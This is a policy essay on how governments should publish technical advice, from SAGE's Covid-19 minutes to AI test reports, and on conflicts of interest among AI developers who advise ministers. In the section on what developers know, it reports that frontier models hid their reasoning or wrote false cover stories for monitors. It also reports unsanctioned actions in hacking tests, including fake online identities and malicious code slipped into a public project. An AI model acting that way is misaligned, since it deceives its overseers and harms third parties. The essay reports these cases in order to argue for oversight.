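Governments should publish most technical advice soon after they receive it, and say why they are withholding the rest and when they will publish it. An adviser can warn the prime minister honestly in private, but outsiders then can't tell whether the warning was sound or what the prime minister did with it. In early 2020, British ministers said they were following the science but did not publish the advice they were referring to.

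### SAGE's first four months

SAGE had been meeting for almost two months when the government released the first batch of its papers on 20 March 2020, three days before the lockdown. A second batch followed on 30 March. On 4 May the government named the participants who had agreed to be named, and on 29 May it published the minutes of every meeting so far. From then on, it normally published minutes and papers within two weeks of a meeting, unless ministers were still considering the policy or publishing them would endanger national security.

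On 13 March 2020, SAGE, the UK government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, unanimously forecast a second peak of Covid-19. Outside scientists had to wait eleven weeks to read that forecast, by which time the country had been in lockdown for more than two months.

Officials kept SAGE's advice secret mainly out of habit. Vallance told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that "established practice" was to release SAGE's minutes only after a crisis had ended. That delay is tolerable in an emergency that lasts a few weeks. There were also concerns about security and about ministers' need to consider options in confidence. The Inquiry heard that most of the scientists would have welcomed publication. Vallance started the process that led to publication, and later said the minutes should have been released from the beginning.

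Outsiders might have corrected a claim Whitty made in March 2020, when he warned that people might tire of restrictions that began too early, an idea known as "behavioural fatigue". Michie, Ball, Wilsdon and West (2022), in *Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19*, write that this was not a recognised scientific concept and that nobody had taken it to SAGE's behavioural subgroup, in which Michie and West took part. About 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking the government for its evidence. They could object only because Whitty had mentioned the idea in public. If the government had been publishing SAGE's papers, they could also have seen that the subgroup had not endorsed it. We can't know whether publication would have brought the lockdown forward.

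### Independent SAGE

David King, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, responded to the secrecy in spring 2020 by setting up a rival group of scientists called Independent SAGE. It held weekly public briefings where anyone could ask questions. According to Michie and colleagues, up to 20,000 people watched each one, and MPs, city mayors and charities took part in the group's work. Michie and West belonged to the group, so they were partly reviewing their own work, and a large audience doesn't show that the advice was right.

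Critics objected to Independent SAGE's name because people could easily confuse the group with SAGE, and because "independent" implied that SAGE was compromised. Michie and colleagues reply that the two groups shared some members and rarely differed much in their advice. That weakens the charge that Independent SAGE confused the public, but it also means the group was less of a check on SAGE than its name suggests. Its main contribution was to explain the science in public and take questions, which the government could have arranged itself.

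The group carried on after the government began publishing SAGE's minutes. Michie and colleagues call those minutes "rather general, and timid in their recommendations", and say it was not always clear how well they reflected the discussion. Even if a summary is published on time, it gives outsiders little to check if it is bland.

### Does openness improve trust or advice?

Hallett writes that "transparency builds trust" but cites no measurement of it. The UK's four governments differed in how open they were. Wales published nearly all its advisory group's documents from May 2020. Scotland published short summaries from the start but no full minutes until November. Northern Ireland did not publish its group's minutes or even give them to its own Executive Committee. Hallett doesn't compare public trust across the four, and they differed in too many other ways for a simple comparison to show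 whether openness increased trust.

Better evidence comes from an experiment on vaccines. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a vaccine. People who read a frank account of its drawbacks were less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance lowered trust and did not make people more willing to take the vaccine. Publishing weak evidence for a policy may therefore reduce support for it, which helps explain why ministers are tempted to keep such evidence private. British ministers gave in to a similar temptation over BSE, the cattle disease, when they called beef "perfectly safe" because they feared a panic. The subsequent inquiry made openness one of its central lessons in 2000,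 but the government had to relearn it twenty years later.

Openness might also make advisers less frank with one another. In 1993 the committee that sets American interest rates learned that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts of its meetings, and the Fed then agreed to publish them after five years. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software to compare what members said before and after. Newer members, who had the most to gain from a good reputation, came better prepared but also conformed more. A measure of each member's influence on the discussion suggested that the better preparation outweighed the conformity.

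SAGE's minutes should discourage frank discussion less than a transcript would, because they record conclusions but not who argued for what. A bigger danger is that people who expect publication will move the real discussion to private messages and phone calls. A publication rule should therefore cover any technical finding that reaches a minister, however it gets there.

Ministers also want time to consider their options before newspapers report each one as a plan. This justifies a delay but not permanent secrecy. SAGE's exception for policies still under consideration had no time limit, so ministers could keep a paper private by putting off the decision. The minutes of 21 September 2020, which recommended the "circuit breaker" lockdown, came out three weeks later, on the evening of the day Boris Johnson announced his milder three-tier system. The next day the leader of the opposition, Keir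 Starmer, called for a circuit breaker. Publication let him hold ministers to account, but only after they had decided.

### Threats to advisers

Stuart Wainwright, who ran the Government Office for Science, told the Covid inquiry that publishing SAGE's papers was right but had led to more abuse of scientists (openDemocracy, *Publishing SAGE advice led to abuse of scientists, Covid inquiry told*).

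Two men assaulted Whitty in a London park in June 2021, and he needed police protection for nine months. Someone threatened to cut the throats of Jonathan Van-Tam's family, and the police asked the family in the middle of the night to move out for a few days. Devi Sridhar, who advised the Scottish Government without pay, received death threats and told the Inquiry she did not know whether she would serve on an advisory group again.

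Publishing SAGE's papers can't explain all of this abuse. Whitty and Van-Tam regularly appeared at televised press conferences, so they would have been targets anyway. But less well-known participants, such as the Cambridge mathematician Julia Gog, also received abuse, and the release of their names probably made them easier to find. Hallett thinks the phrase "following the science" may have contributed to the abuse, so ministers could reduce the danger to advisers by defending decisions as their own.

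Whitty thinks that publishing advice should be the default, but that the benefits of naming advisers may not justify the risk if people target them or their families. However, outsiders can't check an adviser's financial ties without knowing who the adviser is, which is a strong reason to publish names. Governments can publish the advice at once and the names slightly later, after each adviser has had security advice, and let anyone under threat ask for anonymity. Anonymity would protect AI specialists less well, because their field is so small that a job title may be enough to identify someone.

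The UK Government says that SAGE participants already get detailed advice on personal and online security, and has promised to update their terms and support by 2027. It should do the same for outside experts who help AISI.

### Publishing the economic advice too

By summer 2020 anyone could read SAGE's papers, but the government still kept its economic advice private. That made science look like the main influence on policy, even though economic concerns were a major reason the government eased restrictions that summer. Angela McLean thought the press conferences had the same effect, because scientists stood beside ministers and nobody represented the other evidence.

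The secrecy also protected poor work from criticism. In September 2020 officials wrote a paper to prepare the chancellor for a meeting on the circuit breaker. They called its likely economic effects "catastrophic" and "severe", and advised him to "push back strongly". But they did not analyse what would happen to the economy without a circuit breaker, as infections and deaths rose. Outside economists would probably have spotted this within a day, because judging the cost of a policy requires comparing it with the alternative. In October Johnson was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis".

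Ministers can reasonably keep part of such a paper private. "Push back strongly" is advice on how to handle colleagues in a meeting, and publishing it would only make officials put less in writing. But the estimate of economic damage is technical advice, and the government could have published it alongside SAGE's estimate of infections.

Hallett recommended that in a "whole-system civil emergency" the UK's governments routinely publish technical advice on scientific, economic and social matters, along with the minutes of expert groups, as early as they can. She allowed exceptions for good reasons, such as national security, personal safety, commercial confidentiality and legal privilege.

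The UK Government's reply of March 2026 was vague. Much of it was about other kinds of communication, such as a website that tells households how to prepare for emergencies. On scientific advice, the government cited 2024 guidance under which SAGE's papers will be published "as and when appropriate", with redactions where necessary, and said officials would try to publish as soon as practicable. It made no specific commitment on economic advice. It also left "the government of the day" to weigh the risks of publishing against factors that include "public opinion". Public opinion is a bad reason to withhold evidence, because the public is most likely to object when the evidence for a policy is weak.

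Even if accepted in full, Hallett's recommendation would do little for advice on AI, because it applies only during an emergency. Most of the important advice will reach ministers at other times, such as when a test result comes in a week before a model's release.

### What an AI test report could give away

The case for secrecy is stronger for AI than it was for Covid-19 because an AI test report, unlike SAGE's minutes on the virus, can help criminals misuse the technology. If AISI published the algorithm it used to break a chatbot's safeguards, other people could run it. An attacker could even use a ranking of models by how much they help with weapons to choose which one to use.

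Testers also have to protect their tests. If they publish every question, developers may train new models on the answers, deliberately or not, and the next result will mean very little. Publication could also reveal company secrets, such as the abilities and release date of an unfinished model, and news of a bad result could move share prices. And since AISI and CAISI test models with the developer's consent, a developer that dislikes what they publish can refuse access to its next model.

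These are reasons to withhold particular details, not whole reports. A minister, a hospital or a rival scientist can learn a lot from how many attempts the testers made, whether they had removed the safeguards, how often the model gave dangerous help, and how confident they are in their results. None of that explains how to make a weapon. US government researchers publish crash-test results for new cars, as ABC News points out. Many AI results, such as whether a model invents facts or repeats a foreign government's propaganda, are no more dangerous to publish than those.

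AISI already works roughly this way. In May 2024 it published results for five models under colour names such as Red and Blue, which let readers see the general level of danger without learning which model was worst. In April 2026 it published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos under the model's real name. But AISI chooses what to publish, and outsiders cannot tell how many results it has kept back or why.

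### Why CAISSI stopped reporting

The American centre used to publish evaluations of named models. Its reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek, in September 2025 and May 2026, described security weaknesses and compared the models with American ones. The reports stopped in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause them while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409. A month earlier, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department had removed a section about the centre's testing agreements from its website without explanation.

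A short pause would have been reasonable while officials worked out which findings had become secret because of the order's classified testing. But ABC News reported in November that the centre was still not publishing its research, and the White House did not respond to the network's specific questions about it. National security is also a weak reason for withholding reports like those on DeepSeek. Anyone can download and test DeepSeek's models, so withholding the reports hides little from a capable attacker, but it deprives a small business choosing a model of a free warning.

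The halt is partial. On 24 November the centre asked for public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI model, and "SI" is the administration's term for AI. Outsiders can therefore criticise the centre's proposed methods, but they can't see whether it follows them or what it finds.

Members of both parties in Congress have objected to the halt in publication. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June. He supported the National Security Agency's new role but asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", because its findings help American researchers and discourage companies from using unsafe Chinese models. He also noted that the order lets the agency's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.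 In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, pointed out that the administration's own AI Action Plan had directed the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models. The plan includes the words "as appropriate", so the halt may not breach it, but nobody has explained why publication is no longer appropriate.

The testing framework that the White House finalised in August has been just as hard to see. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had still not released it. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained 132 pages of records, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement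 with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Participating companies presumably must learn at least some of the rules, so the secrecy mainly affects Congress, the public and independent scientists.

Five Democratic senators warned in August that a "black-box" process for restricting models could make American AI look unreliable to foreign customers. Their evidence, CyberScoop reports, includes the near doubling of a Chinese AI company's share price while Anthropic's models were under export controls. That rise is weak evidence that secrecy did harm, since the controls would have helped a competitor even if the government had fully explained them. No one has shown that the halt changed what the centre tells the White House, either. The clearest loss is that outside researchers can no longer find mistakes in the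 centre's results before officials act on them.

### A publication rule for AI advice

A good rule would require officials to publish advice by default and justify each exception. It would also require them to decide separately whether to publish each part of a test report, because the parts carry different risks.

| Part of the advice | When to publish it | Reason for any delay |
|---|---|---|
| The question, who asked it and who answered | At once, or on the model's release | An unreleased model may be a trade secret |
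| The main finding, the number of attempts and the testers' confidence | Two weeks after it reaches ministers, or on release | Ministers need time to decide |
| Economic and social analysis | With the decision | It may affect share prices |
| The method used to break safeguards | After a fix, with a review at 90 days | Attackers could copy it |
| Test questions | A few at once, the rest when testers stop using them | Developers could train models on them |
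| Working details of a weapon | Never | They stay dangerous |

The 90 days come from software security. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker that long to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Since 2025 it has also announced within about a week which product has a flaw and when the deadline falls, without describing the flaw. Governments could copy this by publishing the question even when they withhold the answer. An entry in a public register might read:

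> On 3 March the science secretary asked AISI whether a newly released model helps novices make a toxic chemical more than a search engine does. Ministers received the answer on 14 March. We are withholding it because the developer has not yet fixed a weakness that the testers used. An independent reviewer agreed with the decision to withhold it on 16 March. We will publish the answer, or explain why we still can't, by 12 June.

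The deadline should trigger a review rather than automatic release, because some dangers can't be fixed. A company can repair a chatbot it runs itself, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Officials should not be the only judges of their own redactions, since they may be tempted to hide embarrassing results as well as dangerous ones. A reviewer from outside the department that commissioned the advice, with security clearance and technical help, could compare the full report with the public version. To avoid delay, the department could publish the redacted version first and later restore any passage the reviewer thinks it should not have cut. The reviewer should report each year how often the department restored passages. Freedom-of-information law is a useful last resort, but the American lawsuit shows that it may produce little while a policy is still new.

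Legislators need to see more than the public does. The five senators asked for "an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk, and that format would suit most test reports. In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee already reads secret documents about the intelligence agencies and marks removed passages in its published reports with asterisks. Parliament could give this committee, or a similar one, access to AISI's unpublished findings. Its members could not tell voters what they had read, but they could say whether ministers had described it honestly. They would need a few security-cleared technical staff to help them judge.

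Testers should also withhold the same kinds of detail every time. If AISI published every reassuring result and withheld the alarming ones, criminals would soon learn to look for the models it had not written about.

Someone has to enforce the publication deadlines. The committee that advises the UK on vaccines was supposed to publish its minutes within six weeks, but Michie and colleagues found that it failed to do so for most of 2021, while it was deciding whether to recommend Covid vaccines for children. If a department misses a deadline for AI advice, the reviewer should be able to publish the register entry without the minister's permission.

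## What goes wrong when AI developers are also the leading experts?

A publication rule covers only what reaches the government, and much of the best evidence about advanced AI stays inside the companies that build it. Ministers therefore depend on people who assess the technology they earn their living from. Research on medicine points to two dangers: advisers with company ties tend to give somewhat more favourable advice, and a company that controls the evidence can keep others from checking whether the advice was right.

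### What developers know

Developers see new models before anyone else, and some models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were using it heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions, so the reasons for keeping it in-house may be innocent. But a test tied to a release, as in the American scheme, would not cover it.

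Developers also hold the training records, which show what behaviour they rewarded and when a fault first appeared. An outside tester who catches a finished model deceiving people can't easily tell how it learned to do so. The developers' incident logs show how often a model tried something forbidden, including attempts that a safeguard stopped. Without the logs, a minister hears only about the few incidents that became public and can't work out how common such attempts are.

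Many of the specialists work for companies too. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, found that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. These figures are a few years old and cover all of AI. Industry's share of the people who understand the most capable models is probably higher, because hardly any university can afford to train one.

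Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 2026) that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers said that the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

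Two dozen anonymous employees can't show how many of their colleagues agree, and worried employees had more reason than others to talk to a reporter. But no outsider could check the claim without access to the models and the logs. A minister who had looked only at public models would not have assessed the systems the claim was about.

### Six ties that can bias advice

A conflict of interest creates a risk of bias, whether or not the person's advice is actually biased. At least six kinds of tie affect advice on AI, and they don't all bias it in the same direction.

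| Tie | Example | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | A developer's safety researcher briefs a minister | Towards views the employer can accept |
| Shares | An adviser owns stock in a developer | Against rules that would delay sales |
| Research grants | A professor gets money, computing time or early access to models from a developer | Towards not offending the developer |
| Hopes of a job | A government tester would like to join a developer | Towards not offending the developer |
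| Donor funding | A think tank depends on gifts from people who fear AI | Towards treating the danger as serious |
| A view long defended | A scientist has argued for years that AI is, or isn't, dangerous | Towards the scientist's existing view |

Share ownership matters much more as a conflict of interest in AI than in medicine. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* found that 135 of 254 people who wrote Danish medical guidelines had company ties. Most had worked as consultants, speakers or research partners, and only ten owned shares. At AI developers, shares are a normal part of pay. Anthropic has gone public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was also aiming for a potentially record-breaking share sale. A single regulation could change the value of an employee's shares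 by more than a doctor earns from years of speaking fees.

Some financial ties create conflicting incentives. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and also pays for research on catastrophic risks from AI. A researcher who takes his money depends on someone who both fears the technology and has invested in it.

An expert's commitment to a long-held view is the hardest conflict of interest to avoid. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* cites a report on researchers who have staked their careers on a theory and are likely to resist the conclusion that their whole field was mistaken. These researchers may never have taken money from a company. A panel that excluded all employees of AI developers would have fewer financial conflicts of interest, but it would still have conflicts of this kind.

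### Biased answers and missing questions

If an adviser reads the evidence too favourably, a second expert can look at the same evidence and object. But if an AI developer has chosen which studies to run, the second expert cannot check the results of studies it chose not to run.

Drug trials show how the choice of question can determine the answer without anyone saying anything false. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. Their title, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, sums up the result. In 90% of the trials sponsored by a drug company, the sponsor's own drug did better overall. A sponsor can get this result by, for example, giving the rival drug at a dose too low to work well or high enough to cause side effects.

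AI developers also influence which questions researchers study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five developers and six universities. The developers increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Developers may be doing the research they are best placed to do, but outsiders can't easily fill the gap because the developers have the records of how people use the models.

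Developers can also discourage unwelcome tests. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues warned in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies' terms of use allow them to suspend researchers who probe a model's safeguards without permission. A minister who hears there is "no evidence" of a problem should therefore ask who was able to look for it.

### What researchers have measured in medicine

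The best evidence on company funding comes from medicine, where companies have sponsored thousands of studies. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, published Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues' *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), which combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

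On most standard measures the sponsored studies were as good as the others, and their blinding (concealing who received which treatment) was better, so poor methods did not explain the difference. Companies may choose to study products more likely to work, so part of the gap may not be bias. But Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies, which better products can't explain.

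*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, a smaller study, shows the same problem more starkly. It covers 31 reviews of research on artificially sweetened drinks and weight. Of the 22 reviews with at least one author who had ties to the food industry, 18 reached a conclusion favourable to the drinks, compared with one of the other nine. Yet only four of those 22 had clearly favourable *results*, so most of the favourable conclusions rested on unclear or unfavourable evidence. Ministers should therefore look at a developer's test results before they read its conclusion that the risk is low.

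The evidence that ties change a whole panel's advice is less certain. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review in which guidelines were 1.26 times as likely to recommend a product when there were conflicts of interest. The margin of error ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so there could be a large effect or none.

Studies of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are more informative because its outside advisers vote on individual drugs. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) covered 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one adviser or voting consultant disclosed a conflict of interest. The link between conflicts and votes was weak, and excluding everyone with a conflict would not have reversed any of the votes studied.

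In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) found a stronger effect by separating kinds of financial tie. The study covers nearly 1,400 advisers who voted between 1997 and 2011. Advisers without ties had about a 52% chance of voting for a company's drug, compared with 63% for those with ties only to that company and 84% for those who sat on its advisory board and on no competitor's. Advisers with ties to many firms showed no such bias. Companies may invite scientists who already like their drugs, so the board seats did not necessarily cause the votes.

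Developers' staff resemble the FDA advisers who had ties to only one company, since an OpenAI employee usually owns shares in OpenAI and not in its rivals. Their ties are probably stronger, because a salary is worth more than a few consulting fees. But AI has no comparable body of measurements. The FDA's advisers also voted on drugs that had been through clinical trials, whereas advice on loss of control over AI leaves far more room for judgement, and so for bias.

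### The flu advice of 2009

In 2004 guidance, the World Health Organization (WHO) said that governments planning to use antiviral drugs in an influenza pandemic would need to stockpile them in advance, and many did. On 11 June 2009 the WHO declared swine flu a pandemic, which activated contracts some governments had signed to buy vaccine. The WHO had taken advice from an emergency committee but kept almost all the members' names secret, saying this protected them from outside pressure. The pandemic turned out to be milder than many governments had planned for, and critics began to ask who had gained from the declaration.

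A year later Deborah Cohen of the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and Philip Carter of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (2010). They reported that three scientists who helped prepare the 2004 guidance had done paid work for Roche, which sells the antiviral Tamiflu, or GlaxoSmithKline, which sells a rival drug, Relenza. Fred Hayden, who wrote the section on antivirals, confirmed that Roche was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. The scientists had declared such ties elsewhere, but the WHO did not publish them with the guidance.

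Cohen and Carter did not show that the payments had changed the advice. Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general, replied that commercial interests had entered her decisions "at no time, not for one second". The WHO named the committee's members in August 2010, when the pandemic was over. Several of them had declared ties to drug or vaccine companies.

The official review, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, came out in May 2011. The reviewers found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions or tried to. They criticised the WHO's weak procedures for disclosing and managing conflicts of interest, and thought that keeping the names secret for months had fed suspicion. The WHO had commissioned the review of its own conduct, and documents and interviews seldom reveal whether a payment changed someone's mind, but the critics had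 not produced better evidence.

Roche's control of the evidence on its flu drug Tamiflu did more demonstrable harm. The claim that Tamiflu prevented serious complications rested heavily on a 2003 analysis of ten company trials, eight of which had never been published in full. Cochrane's researchers began asking for the complete reports in 2009 and got them only in 2013. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) then concluded that the drug shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3, and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. By then Britain had spent £424 million stockpiling Tamiflu. A Roche-funded study did link such drugs to fewer deaths among hospital patients, so the stockpile may still have been worth having.

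Advisers with no company ties could have made the same recommendation, because they would have read the same incomplete evidence. An independent panel on AI that saw only what developers chose to publish would also be relying on incomplete evidence.

### Do developers exaggerate the danger?

Critics have accused AI developers of exaggerating the risk of catastrophe to attract attention, or to get rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser who now co-chairs PCAST, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to suit the industry it governs. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made a similar accusation against large technology companies in 2023. Both men had invested in AI companies that strict rules might burden, so they too had a financial interest in how AI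 is regulated.

One early warning looks excessive. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that is weak by today's standards, because people might use it to produce disinformation. The company released it that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The delay brought OpenAI a lot of publicity, though it may also have been an honest precaution.

Testimony from developers' staff suggests that they are more worried in private than in public, the opposite of what we would expect if the recent warnings were mainly marketing. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said this was "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives choose milder words for the press. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)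 reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly agreed. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The employees who spoke to Mills were anonymous, so they had no publicity to gain.

Outside testers have also confirmed some of the behaviour behind the warnings. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into a public software project. The count alone doesn't show how often models do this, and 19 actions in a hundred test runs would be much more alarming than 19 in a million. But the testers don't sell AI, and they didn't have to rely on a company's word that the actions happened.

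The charge about rivals doesn't fit the companies' proposals well. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's position that frontier safety rules should cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories, not startups or small developers. Such rules could still burden a newcomer that reached the frontier, but they would have little effect on a small company that never did.

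### Do developers play it down?

The opposite charge is that developers describe the danger in general terms and then resist any rule that would bind them. Their record in legislatures gives this some support. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Sam Altman suggested licensing to the Senate in 2023. Three years later he urged Congress to reject any requirement for government approval before a release, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026).

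On the same visit, Altman asked for more money for CAISSI, then called CAISI. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI detailed its proposal that Congress make the centre permanent, let it hire quickly at competitive pay, and eventually require it to evaluate the most capable models before release. Under this plan, the centre could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. If it missed its deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

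More funding would help a centre with $10 million a year, and ministers shouldn't dismiss a good idea just because a company gains from it. OpenAI does stand to gain. A respected government test would reassure its customers, and a well-funded tester without power to block releases would weaken the case for requiring a licence. The deadline clause makes the funding crucial, because if Congress passed the clause without the money, the most capable models could go on sale untested whenever the centre fell behind.

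By September OpenAI was asking for mandatory national rules and backing California bills that, as Lehane acknowledges, it had not endorsed before. He attributes the change to a recent jump in what models can do. Some coverage overstated the request. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among OpenAI's demands, but Lehane describes that gate as a step OpenAI had taken with its own Astra model.

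### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has a reputation as the most safety-minded frontier developer, so its draft legislation is a good test of the charge. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a federal AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July.

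Both bills would have outside evaluators assess developers for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to be licensed, while the draft would let them certify themselves without a licence. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that these evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

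To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the danger was imminent, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) gives the threshold as a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that it would not be required to consider the harm from *not* blocking the model.

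The word "imminent" suits a model that criminals could use tomorrow to attack a hospital, but it fits loss of control poorly, because testers may find that a model conceals its aims without being able to say when, or whether, anyone will be hurt. A legislator can easily miss this kind of technical choice in a bill.

The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It was weaker on state rules and on blocking releases than the company's proposals in June. That month the company asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). Its June framework would have let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic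 Governance of Frontier AI*.

Anthropic's defence is partly convincing. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see its ideas written as legislation, and that the text left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replies that even an opening offer shows what a company would accept. Anthropic also had reason to want a judge involved, because a court can stop officials from blocking a model to punish its maker. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and in June the government had suspended foreign nationals' access to two of them. Hashim criticises the draft harshly overall but thinks its rules on company security, containment failures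 and automated AI research improve on those in the FRONTIER Act.

After the criticism, Cimino promised to revise the wording on state laws. On 7 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the override was too broad and that the company should not have presented the text as a complete bill, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (凤凰网, 2026). He said Anthropic would support mandatory testing, with federal rules serving mainly as a minimum that states could exceed.

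In this episode, Anthropic, a company that warns loudly about AI, proposed terms that would have protected it from regulators, though nothing in the episode shows that it hid a technical finding. The evidence from 2026 gives ministers more reason to worry that developers will soften particular rules than that they are inventing the danger.

### When a warning costs the developer money

Developers can fairly reply that some of their warnings have hurt them. Anthropic lost Pentagon business in the March dispute, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). In August OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. That same month Anthropic said its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk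 report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Slowing the release was expensive for OpenAI, which suggests it was not only seeking attention.

A minister can work out roughly how much weight to give a developer's warning by asking how likely the developer would be to make the same statement if the danger were not real. Suppose the minister initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous fault. The other percentages below are invented to show the method.

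| What the developer says | Chance of saying it if the fault exists | Chance of saying it if there is no fault | Minister's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our model is safe" | 70% | 95% | 8% |
| "AI could be catastrophic" | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| "This model has a fault, so we are cancelling a large contract" | 40% | 5% | 47% |

The first two statements barely change the estimate, because a developer might well make them whether or not its model is faulty. The third changes it a lot, even though a developer with a faulty model would make it less than half the time.

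Withholding a model or warning about its risks can hurt a company less than it seems to. A company that keeps a model from the public can still use it internally to write code and train the next one. Companies that sell shares also have to tell investors about serious risks, and investors can sue those that don't, so a warning in a share prospectus may protect the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* notes that within a fortnight OpenAI and Anthropic both published warnings, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidential papers for a stock-market listing.

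When people make a great personal sacrifice to give a warning, as Coxon did by giving up his job, that is good evidence that they believe it, but it doesn't show that they are right. Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, and colleagues who see the same internal results can make the same mistake. To find out whether they are right about a particular model, a government needs someone outside the company who can examine it.

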